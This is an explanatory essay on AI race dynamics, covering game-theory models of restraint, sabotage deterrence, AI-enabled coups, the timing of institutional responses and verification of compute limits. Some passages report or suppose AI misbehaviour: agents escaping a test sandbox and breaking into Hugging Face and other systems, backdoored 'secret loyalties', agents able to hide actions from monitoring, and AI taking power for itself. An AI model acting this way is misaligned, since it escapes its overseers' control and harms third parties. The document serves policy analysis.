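Adding teams to a race can make disaster less likely. When capability matters far more than cutting corners (μ = 6), enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 2 to 0.5 per cent. This is because only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

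The exact percentages depend on convenient assumptions, such as evenly spread capabilities, so the direction of each effect matters more than its size. The model also treats safety purely as a delay, but some safety work makes a product better, because customers don't want an agent that deletes their files. The model applies best to precautions against rare disasters, because customers would never notice those precautions.

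### When restraint can hold

Two states deciding whether to race face a simpler choice. Suppose they get these payoffs, with the first state's listed first:

| | Second state holds back | Second state races |
|---|---|---|
| **First state holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First state races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two states face a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each gets more by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if neither had raced.

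Now suppose that racing also endangers everyone, so both states lose 3 whenever either of them races:

| | Second state holds back | Second state races |
|---|---|---|
| **First state holds back** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **First state races** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

If the second state holds back, the first now does better to hold back too, getting 3 instead of 2. If the second races, the first still does better to race, getting −2 instead of −3. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, meaning neither state gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a rabbit if they doubt the others.

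Restraint therefore requires some trust. If q is the probability that the other state holds back, restraint gives an expected payoff of 3q − 3(1 − q) and racing gives 2q − 2(1 − q), so restraint is better only if q is above 50 per cent. If the shared loss were 6, q would only need to be above 20 per cent.

The shared loss each government expects from racing also depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 30 and racing carries a 10 per cent chance of one, the expected loss is 3. A government that puts the chance at 5 per cent expects a loss of only 1.5 and will race whatever its rival does. The more worried government then has to race too, because holding back alone is its worst outcome.

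Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, use the same structure. The country that gets AGI first receives V₁, the other receives V₂, and both lose c if either accelerates. When only one accelerates, the restrained country still has a chance x of arriving first. Accelerating against a restrained rival therefore raises a country's chance from 0.5 to 1 − x, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

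(0.5 − x)(V₁ − V₂) > c.

If arriving first is worth 10, arriving second is worth 2 and x is 0.25, the left side is 2, so restraint is an equilibrium only if the shared loss exceeds 2. If a credible promise to share the benefits raised the value of arriving second to 6, a loss above 1 would be enough. Governments can therefore make restraint easier without agreeing on a higher estimate of the danger.

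Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose a strategy and keep to it over many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in any given round. Suppose accelerating has a net advantage of 1 in the round when AGI arrives, while mutual restraint pays 0.25 more than accelerating alone in each round when it doesn't. Restraint is then an equilibrium only if the chance of AGI arriving is below 20 per cent per round. An agreement that works while AGI is distant could therefore fail as AGI gets close, when safety matters most.

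*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper by Root (2026), begins with a more pessimistic game. The United States and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the option to strike first makes competition worse. Repetition helps in many games because players can punish cheating later, so its effect must depend heavily on what happens between rounds. As in the second table, shared dangers can make cooperation possible. For Root, these include misuse and the spread of dangerous technology as well as misalignment.

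*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely catastrophe has to be for restraint to be an equilibrium. If victory is W better than nobody building superintelligence, and catastrophe is D worse, the threshold probability is W/(W + D). It is 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good. One reader replies that an ageing ruler might see superintelligence as his only chance to avoid dying. If he values victory as much as he fears catastrophe, the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

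The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes what a hard-to-escape AI race might look like. Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. Explaining the danger would not help much, since both already accept it. Each would need evidence that the other had stopped.

Inspections could provide that evidence, but Armstrong and colleagues' result suggests a drawback. An inspector who checks whether a laboratory has paused a training run may also learn that the laboratory is only a month behind the leader, which could make the leader less careful if the agreement collapses. The best inspections would therefore show whether a state was keeping its promises while revealing as little as possible about its systems' capabilities.

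### What the games leave out

These games treat each state as a single player that knows the payoffs, but a president may want restraint while several companies race each other, and a company's managers may not know which precautions their researchers are skipping. Abraham and colleagues list other omissions, including private information, unequal risks and the possibility that faster development causes small accidents, leading to a public backlash that slows everything down. A country that arrives second might even do better, by copying what worked and avoiding the leader's mistakes.

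The games also assume that both sides are racing for the same goal. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is less central to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley. If Chinese leaders care more about using AI in factories than about reaching AGI first, an American government that sees a prisoner's dilemma could start a race that China had not planned to enter.

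Most importantly, the size of the prize is an input to these models. Governments would have much less reason to take large risks if being first brought a few years of higher profits than if it brought control of the world.

### From a lead to a decisive advantage

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for one actor to overcome all others if it chooses. Amadori and colleagues use "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first developer of superintelligence would gain such an advantage. On this view, the leader would pull further ahead as AI took over AI research. It would then use its AI to develop weapons and defences its rivals could not match, disable their forces easily, and stop their AI projects so that none could catch up.

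A small lead could become large even if everyone improves along the same path. Suppose a rival is always six months behind. If software efficiency doubles every six months, the leader's software is twice as efficient. If it doubles every month, the leader is six doublings ahead, and its software is 64 times as efficient. The gap would shrink again once progress slowed, so the leader would have a limited time to use it.

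The rival could shorten that period by imitation or theft. Developers who know that a method works can look for it with more confidence, and researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them. A thief could skip the research. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The thief would still need chips to run it, and with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only a tenth as many copies. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. If both governments prepare in this way, neither can count on keeping a long lead.

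Nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle. Suppose a country has 200 hidden launchers and an attacker's AI gives it a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent per launcher, there is about an 18 per cent chance that at least one survives. An attacker might do better by disabling the command system they all depend on, or by adding missile defences. But the attacker could not fully test either method in advance, and it might lose several cities if it made one mistake.

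CNAS stresses that to turn its lead into power, a state with AGI would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. The state could gain power through economic growth, influence over information or new military capabilities. But it could also lose power if its systems were misaligned or its domestic politics broke down under the strain.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history that being first may matter less than people expect. A technology with uses across the whole economy, he says, favours the country that spreads it most widely, which may not be the country that invented it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States gained more overall because its engineers brought machine tools and interchangeable parts into many industries. By the same reasoning, a country with slightly worse AI and a workforce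 trained to use it could overtake the country that invented AGI.

This argument is convincing for economic power, which takes years to build and so gives others much longer to respond, but it is much less convincing for weapons. The atomic bomb had a military effect without first spreading through the US economy. A decisive advantage is therefore most plausible if AI yields something that one organisation can use quickly, before a rival has time to copy it or hide its forces, such as a cyberattack that disables the rival's defences.

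### Seizing power inside a country

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a group that could never overpower the world's armies might still use AI to take over its own government. The paper is the subject of AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

A conventional coup needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or reveal the plot. If 50 people have to keep a secret and each has a 5 per cent chance of revealing it, the probability that it stays secret is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. If AI systems do most of the work and only five people need to know, the probability rises to about 77 per cent.

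The same systems could also have *secret loyalties*. For example, an engineer or executive at an AI company might train a model to behave normally for everyone but obey him at a chosen moment. The army might then test the model, find nothing wrong and install it in its drones. If the model also helps to train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them. Amadori and colleagues note that someone outside the company could also insert such a backdoor through a cyberattack.

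A group could also gain an advantage from *exclusive access* to the most capable AI. Suppose a company's managers keep their best model for internal use. They could have a million copies study the government's weaknesses, plan a campaign of persuasion and look for flaws in military software. Legislators and journalists would have only the older public model, and no one outside the company would have AI good enough to work out what the managers were doing.

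Several obstacles could make this difficult. Armies adopt new equipment slowly and could keep people in charge of weapons for decades, so a plotter with excellent software would still have to win over soldiers. Several companies may have models of similar quality, and one company's AI might expose another's plot. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse illegal orders from anyone, including the developer's chief executive. That would make an AI army harder to misuse than a human one, if nobody had tampered with the training.

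A plotter also has to trust the AI. A comment on the forum post *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who lets AI systems seize power on his behalf makes it very easy for misaligned systems to take that power for themselves. The risk might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one could try anyway and cause an AI takeover.

Armies are adopting AI slowly, which offers good protection against internal plots for now, but a race between states could weaken that protection. A government that fears falling behind may automate its forces sooner, combine its AI projects and keep their work secret. Each step could help it against a foreign rival but would also leave fewer people inside the country who could notice a plot or refuse to take part. A government can reduce this danger by giving several independent bodies access to the best AI systems and letting outside auditors check those systems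 for hidden loyalties.

### Deterring a race by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter each other from seeking sole dominance in AI. Under *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), a state that bids aggressively for dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They could secretly corrupt its training runs or, at the extreme, physically damage its data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

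In the first payoff table, a state that races alone gets 5, compared with 3 if both hold back. If successful sabotage would leave it with nothing, racing alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of that exceeds 40 per cent, because the expected payoff falls below 3. Restraint then becomes an equilibrium even for governments that do not believe AI is dangerous in itself.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that this would be stable, and Mazarr develops the objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The threat may not be credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious time to act. A state could strike too early and start a war over an ordinary training run, or wait so long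 that its rival may already be able to block the attack.

False alarms would make this worse. Suppose a real bid for dominance happens in 2 per cent of years, and a state's intelligence service detects 90 per cent of real bids but also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other years. Only about 27 per cent of its alarms would be real. If two states watched each other this way for a decade and neither made a real bid, there would be a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

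Mazarr also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, each side could absorb an attack and still retaliate, so neither had to hurry in a crisis. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, so it has an incentive to act early, even if its evidence is weak.

Defenders can reply that corrupting one important training run could delay a project by months, with much less risk of war than bombing hundreds of sites. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect states to act against a rival close to dominance whether or not anyone adopts a doctrine. If they are right, openly agreeing on what would provoke sabotage is safer than leaving each government to guess. States could agree on a trigger such as AI taking over nearly all of a project's research, although they would need good access to each other's laboratories to detect it.

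The reply about covert sabotage only partly succeeds. A failed training run can look like an ordinary bug, so a saboteur who wants to deter the next attempt has to reveal its role. That gives the target a reason to retaliate and a clue about how to protect itself. The reply that states will interfere anyway is stronger, because it means critics also need a plan for a government frightened enough to attack. It doesn't make MAIM stable, however.

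Mazarr suggests that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they make those projects and the rest of society harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly puts resilience ahead of winning the race. Mazarr's case depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one country control. A software explosion like the one described earlier would undermine that expectation. It would also be a problem for MAIM, because progress fast enough to make a rival desperate might leave that rival only weeks to notice the danger, check the evidence and decide whether to act.

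## How institutions respond, and whether they respond in time

Institutions need time to notice a danger, check the evidence and decide what to do. An assessment that treats laws and company policies as fixed will probably overstate the danger from AI, because people react to accidents, but it may badly understate the danger if it assumes they will always react in time. It is better to treat the speed of response as an uncertain quantity, like the date of AGI, and ask what determines it.

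### The steps of a response

An institution has to detect a change, agree on what it means, gain the authority to act, take action, and check that people comply. If it can start each step only after finishing the one before, the response time is

R = detection + agreement + authority + action + checking.

Detection is slow when the evidence is inside a company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German news report. The European commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists that Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies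 themselves do not always know what their agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

Careful observers disagree about how fast AI is improving, which slows agreement on how to respond. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the think tank IFP notes in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. Officials risk regulating the wrong thing if they act before such disputes are settled, or acting too late if they wait. One participant in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, pointed out that the EU's AI Act took years to draft and that many people still thought it was rushed.

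Institutions usually need legislation to gain new authority, and their existing authority can have gaps. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so legal specialists doubt that it covers the Hugging Face attack. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* disagrees, arguing that the Act applies once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market.

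Action can stall when several agencies share the work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that this may constrain talks between the United States and China more immediately than mistrust does. Rules can also become outdated. Some governments set extra requirements for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, but Bengio and colleagues warn that developers can now improve a model by giving it more computation when it runs, which such thresholds do not count. Checking compliance requires access to a company's systems and, for some rules, technology that does not exist yet.

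Suppose detection takes one month, agreement three, legislation twelve, action two and checking three. The total is 21 months. At one doubling every four months, METR's time horizon would double about five times in that period. If the institution already has the authority it needs, it can skip legislation, and the total falls to nine months, or just over two doublings. Halving the detection time would save only two weeks.

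A recent EU case shows how existing legal authority can help institutions respond. On 2 December 2026, an EU ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent began to apply. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the same day the Commission used an older law, the Digital Services Act, to question Google, Apple and Meta about such apps.

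### An 18-month wait

The Illinois law SB 315, signed in July 2026, includes an audit duty for AI developers that starts in January 2028. At one doubling every four months, those 18 months are long enough for 4.5 doublings, and

2^4.5 ≈ 23.

If the best system could complete half of all week-long tasks in July 2026, its successors could complete half of all five-month tasks by the time the audits begin. If task length instead doubled every seven months, it would grow only about sixfold.

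The comparison shows that auditors will probably examine systems very different from the ones legislators had in mind. A law that listed only the dangerous abilities of 2026 could miss the ones that matter in 2028, but a law can instead require auditors to examine whatever a company has built by the time of the audit. A time horizon 23 times as long also does not make a system 23 times as dangerous. The delay gives auditors time to hire and train staff.

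*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the general problem as

τ_capability < τ_response,

which means that important changes to AI systems come more often than institutions can assess them and respond. As the paper acknowledges, this does not establish that safeguards will fail. Existing restrictions may already cover a new system, or its developer may hold it back until a response is ready. The wait in Illinois is dangerous only if something irreversible could happen before 2028 that an audit would have prevented.

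### What companies did in 2026

Companies responded fastest. OpenAI paused part of its training in August because of the Hugging Face attack and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused again for 11 days in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During that pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Reuters reported that it also shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

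No law required these pauses, and OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

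A promise to pause is even weaker, because a company can withdraw it. Anthropic had pledged to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. It would therefore keep going when a rival was close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

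Some of the pressure to slow down came from the companies' own staff. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories believed that companies were close to fully automating AI research. IFP finds some evidence for that belief but criticises the letter for giving no specific justification. It also says "pacing" could mean many policies. Under IFP's own version, experts would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research, and a company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and chips to safety research or useful applications.

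In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slower AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate, and governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither promise is legally binding. METR had started assessing Anthropic before the essay appeared. Its assessment shows that such access can produce valuable evidence, although Anthropic withheld much of that evidence from the public.

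### What governments did in 2026

On 29 September, after a summer of incidents with AI agents, six companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), which fits the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

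The companies and officials met again on 3 December and set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of December. The companies also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. The US government has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but unless it does, a company that misses a deadline risks little more than embarrassment.

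State laws do bind companies. California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, before the companies signed the accord. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, a year before the Illinois audit requirement.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers took effect on the AI Act's existing timetable, not in response to the Hugging Face attack. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 6 November, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen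 said that formal investigations could follow.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to begin a dialogue on superintelligence. It would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

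Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, and that Washington had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology days earlier. On the same day as the meeting, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

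The table compares some of these intervals with a time horizon that doubles every four months.

| Response | Interval | Length | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | From the start of the pause to the end | 11 days | 1.06-fold |
| White House accord | From signature to the deadline for hiring an auditor | 3 months | 1.7-fold |
| EU AI Office | From the start of the Hugging Face attack to specific questions about incidents | 4 months | 2-fold |
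| Illinois SB 315 | From signature to the start of the audit duty | 18 months | 23-fold |

The two quickest responses in the table are the ones companies can abandon without breaking a law. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper on AI-controlled robots, counts a response as substantive if it changes an enforceable obligation, starts a formal regulatory review or provides practical support. The EU's questions come close to that standard, but the accord does not yet meet it.

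### How responses affect AI development

Incidents can slow AI development directly. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if they had stopped all its progress, OpenAI would have lost about a fifth of a doubling, at a rate of one doubling every four months. Lasting restrictions could matter more, and OpenAI barred internet access when it resumed training.

Fear of rivals, however, makes governments less willing to restrict AI. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A government that thinks this way may respond to a frightening new capability by speeding up its own AI development, especially if it first sees that capability in another country's AI.

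Some responses also make later ones harder. If a company withholds a dangerous model from the public while still using it for research, fewer people are at risk from misuse. But independent researchers cannot study the model, so the next warning may reach governments later. IFP worries that political leaders will act hastily after a shock, for instance by banning new AI data centres, which would slow dangerous research but also keep people from using AI for other purposes.

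### Whether warnings will come in time

People who expect institutions to adapt can point to the second half of 2026. Within five months of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had paused training twice, six companies had signed an accord, the EU had questioned two of those companies, and the United States and China had agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. The attack did far less damage than the disasters that usually lead to new safety rules. If AI systems keep failing visibly before they become capable of taking over, institutions may improve with each failure.

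The opposing view is that the decisive period could be too short or too well hidden for institutions to respond in time. Hugging Face was an outside victim with good reason to raise the alarm, but a laboratory whose AI was taking over its research might produce no such victim. The Commission official interprets the AI Act as applying to a model in testing only once it escapes, so the Act might not cover an intelligence explosion inside a secure laboratory. According to IFP, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, the year the Illinois audit duty starts.

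Faster research would also make the same institutions less effective. Suppose a clear warning comes 12 months before the last moment when action would help, and a government that already has the authority to act needs nine months to respond. It has three months to spare. If AI doubles the pace of research, the same 12 months of progress take six, and the government responds three months too late.

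The 2026 record is good evidence that institutions react to visible failures, but it provides little evidence about how they would respond to dangers that remain inside a company. For those, governments would need to agree on thresholds and obtain legal powers before a crisis, so that afterwards they would only have to detect the danger, act and check the results. They would also need regular access to company records to tell when a company had crossed a threshold.

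### Whether anyone could check limits on AI training

States are unlikely to limit their AI development if they cannot tell whether their rivals are doing the same. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict large training runs and dangerous research, and track AI chips to verify the limits on training. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine eight proposals for such agreements. They ask whether inspectors could monitor known data centres, keep track of new chips and find hidden ones.

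Known data centres are the easiest to monitor. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work. If they still had doubts, they could cut the power. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a check in which inspectors record short digital fingerprints of all the data entering and leaving a data centre, and the operator later has to show that its declared work matches them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that large training runs need fast connections between groups of chips, so limiting the speed of those connections would limit training.

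New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC produces almost all the most advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the necessary lithography machines. If tracking failed, governments could stop production.

Finding hidden chips is much harder. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to small known companies and unknown owners. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If 1 per cent of the 4.5 million untraced chips were in secret locations, they could fill four clusters of 10,000.

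A cluster of that size could train a very capable model. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If 10,000 of them ran at 40 per cent of full speed for 100 days, they would do

10⁴ × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ calculations.

If an agreement limited training runs to 10²⁴ calculations, a cluster of about 290 chips could break the limit in the same time. It would use about 0.3 megawatts, far too little for satellites to detect reliably.

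Hidden projects would also need fewer chips as software improved. Suppose a dangerous capability requires 100,000 H100s today, and software efficiency doubles every six months. After 3.3 doublings, or about 20 months, 10,000 would be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden chips would be the first part of an agreement to fail as computing requirements dropped. They are more optimistic about measures covering known data centres and new chips, but they consider only technical feasibility, so political or commercial resistance could still defeat those measures.

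An agreement could delay this failure by restricting research into better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) explains why such restrictions would be difficult to check. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Many ideas still need larger tests, which are easier to detect.

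Scher lists 28 possible measures, many of which depend on people. Governments could reward whistleblowers, interview researchers and place auditors inside companies. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Such methods would become less useful if AI did most of the research, because a secret project would involve fewer people who might report it.

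Better detection can make an agreement harder to start. Clark, in *Import AI 468*, describes *Racing to Ruin*, a model by researchers at MIT and Columbia in which two companies decide when to stop a dangerous race. If they trust each other only moderately, faster detection can at first make both less willing to stop, because each loses little by waiting to see whether the other stops. Once detection is fast enough, stopping early becomes stable again.

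Technology cannot settle how much uncertainty a government should accept in an AI agreement. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* compares the problem with negotiations over a nuclear test ban, in which governments made political judgements about how much they could tolerate. The resulting treaty did not cover underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspections. An AI agreement could likewise cover large data centres but leave out small clusters and algorithm research. It could still slow the biggest projects and give governments more time to prepare, but that time would run out once small clusters were powerful enough to be dangerous.

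## What scenarios and simulation games add

A limit on large training runs could work well if only a few companies can build dangerous AI, but it could fail if anyone with a few hundred chips can. Officials deciding on such a limit today don't know which situation they will face. One response is to write out several possible futures and see how the policy would do in each. A *scenario* is a coherent account of one possible course of events, used for planning and not necessarily meant as a prediction. In a simulation game, people take roles inside a scenario and make the decisions themselves.

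### Eight worlds from three questions

To build scenarios, planners choose the uncertainties that matter most to a decision, combine their possible outcomes, discard combinations that make no sense, and work out what would follow from the rest.

Jake Sullivan, the US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman derive eight possible worlds from three questions in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask whether AI will advance to superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs will be hard or easy to copy, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced AI or planning to imitate it later. Each question has two answers, and each combination of answers is one world.

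| World | AI progress | Copying | China | Main task for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Get there first and protect the technology |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Use a large lead in a way other countries can trust |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Prepare society to withstand attacks |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build defences |
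| 5 | Levels off | Hard | Racing | Keep innovating for years and spread American systems early |
| 6 | Levels off | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity |
| 7 | Levels off | Easy | Racing | Get American systems adopted abroad before Chinese ones |
| 8 | Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the standard infrastructure |

The grid makes it easier to test a policy such as export controls on chips. In World 1, the United States would tighten them as far as it could enforce them. In World 3, they would still delay China if it was catching up by stealing models, but would be nearly useless if it had good chips of its own. In World 7, they might hinder the spread of American systems. People who agree about how export controls work may therefore argue about them only because they disagree about which world they are in.

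Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to pick the world they think most likely, test each policy there and in the most dangerous worlds, and watch for signs that a different one is emerging. They acknowledge that the three answers affect each other. For example, they expect China would start racing almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence, so World 2 might not last long.

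A bigger weakness is that none of the three questions asks whether people could control a superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman discuss loss of control within several worlds and suggest that a later version could separate beneficial from dangerous superintelligence. That would change the advice considerably, because reaching superintelligence first in World 1 is no advantage if the winner loses control of its own system. The distinction would split only the four superintelligence worlds, making 12 worlds in all. Adding many more questions would make the grid too big to write out, since ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers.

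### Cutting 512 combinations to ten endings

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, is a set of scenarios for policymakers. The think tank started with 25 factors and kept nine that mattered to policy and were reasonably independent of each other. These include whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, whether anyone has an alignment method that works on systems too capable for people to check, and whether at least 20 countries or regions have agreed to binding limits. The think tank left out job losses, for example, because they depend largely on what AI can do.

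Nine yes-or-no factors have 512 combinations. The Centre describes four rules that together would cut these to 210. It grouped what remained into about ten stories, drafted them year by year, and revised them with help from 20 outside experts. In the early drafts, the escalating US–Chinese rivalry led to war. Some experts thought the two countries might settle into a long standoff, so the published set includes both endings.

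The discarding step needs checking as carefully as the stories. One rule removes futures in which a single developer leads everyone by a year, America's lead over China is under a year, and there is no international agreement. These conditions can all hold if the leading developer is Chinese, because an America that is behind also has a lead of less than a year. The rule therefore removes a future that many American officials worry about. Another rule excludes an arms race before AI can speed up research threefold, although governments might start racing earlier because they expect that speedup.

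The Centre also left out futures in which powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered such futures plausible but less useful for planning. The share of bad endings in the set is therefore not evidence of how likely a bad outcome is, and the Centre deliberately gave no probabilities.

The five final scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff, and each has two endings. In Plateau, progress slows in 2026 and the leading company gambles on one enormous training run. If the run disappoints, investors leave, but people get cheap, useful tools and have time to adapt. If it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download. Outsiders remove that model's safeguards within months, and cyberattacks overwhelm small companies and local governments.

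The Centre concludes that even today's AI will change society considerably and that governments should prepare for several futures at once. Scenarios that give dates soon become outdated. Plateau has AI progress levelling off in late 2026, but by then METR had found that progress at Anthropic was speeding up.

### RAND's eight scenarios

In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) chose scenarios for the size of their effects, including some that are probably unlikely. They assumed that AGI, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, is possible and would transform the world. They interviewed 26 specialists to test and revise their drafts. They sorted the scenarios by whether one actor or several lead the development of AGI, and by whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens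 its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because someone stops it.

In one of the eight scenarios, companies in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, and the United States and its allies gain an advantage over their rivals. This depends on defences keeping pace with new weapons, and on the allies denying chips and data to their rivals. If attackers gained the advantage instead, the same wide access could help terrorists and criminals at every government's expense. The scenario is useful mainly because it makes these assumptions explicit, so officials can watch for evidence that one is failing.

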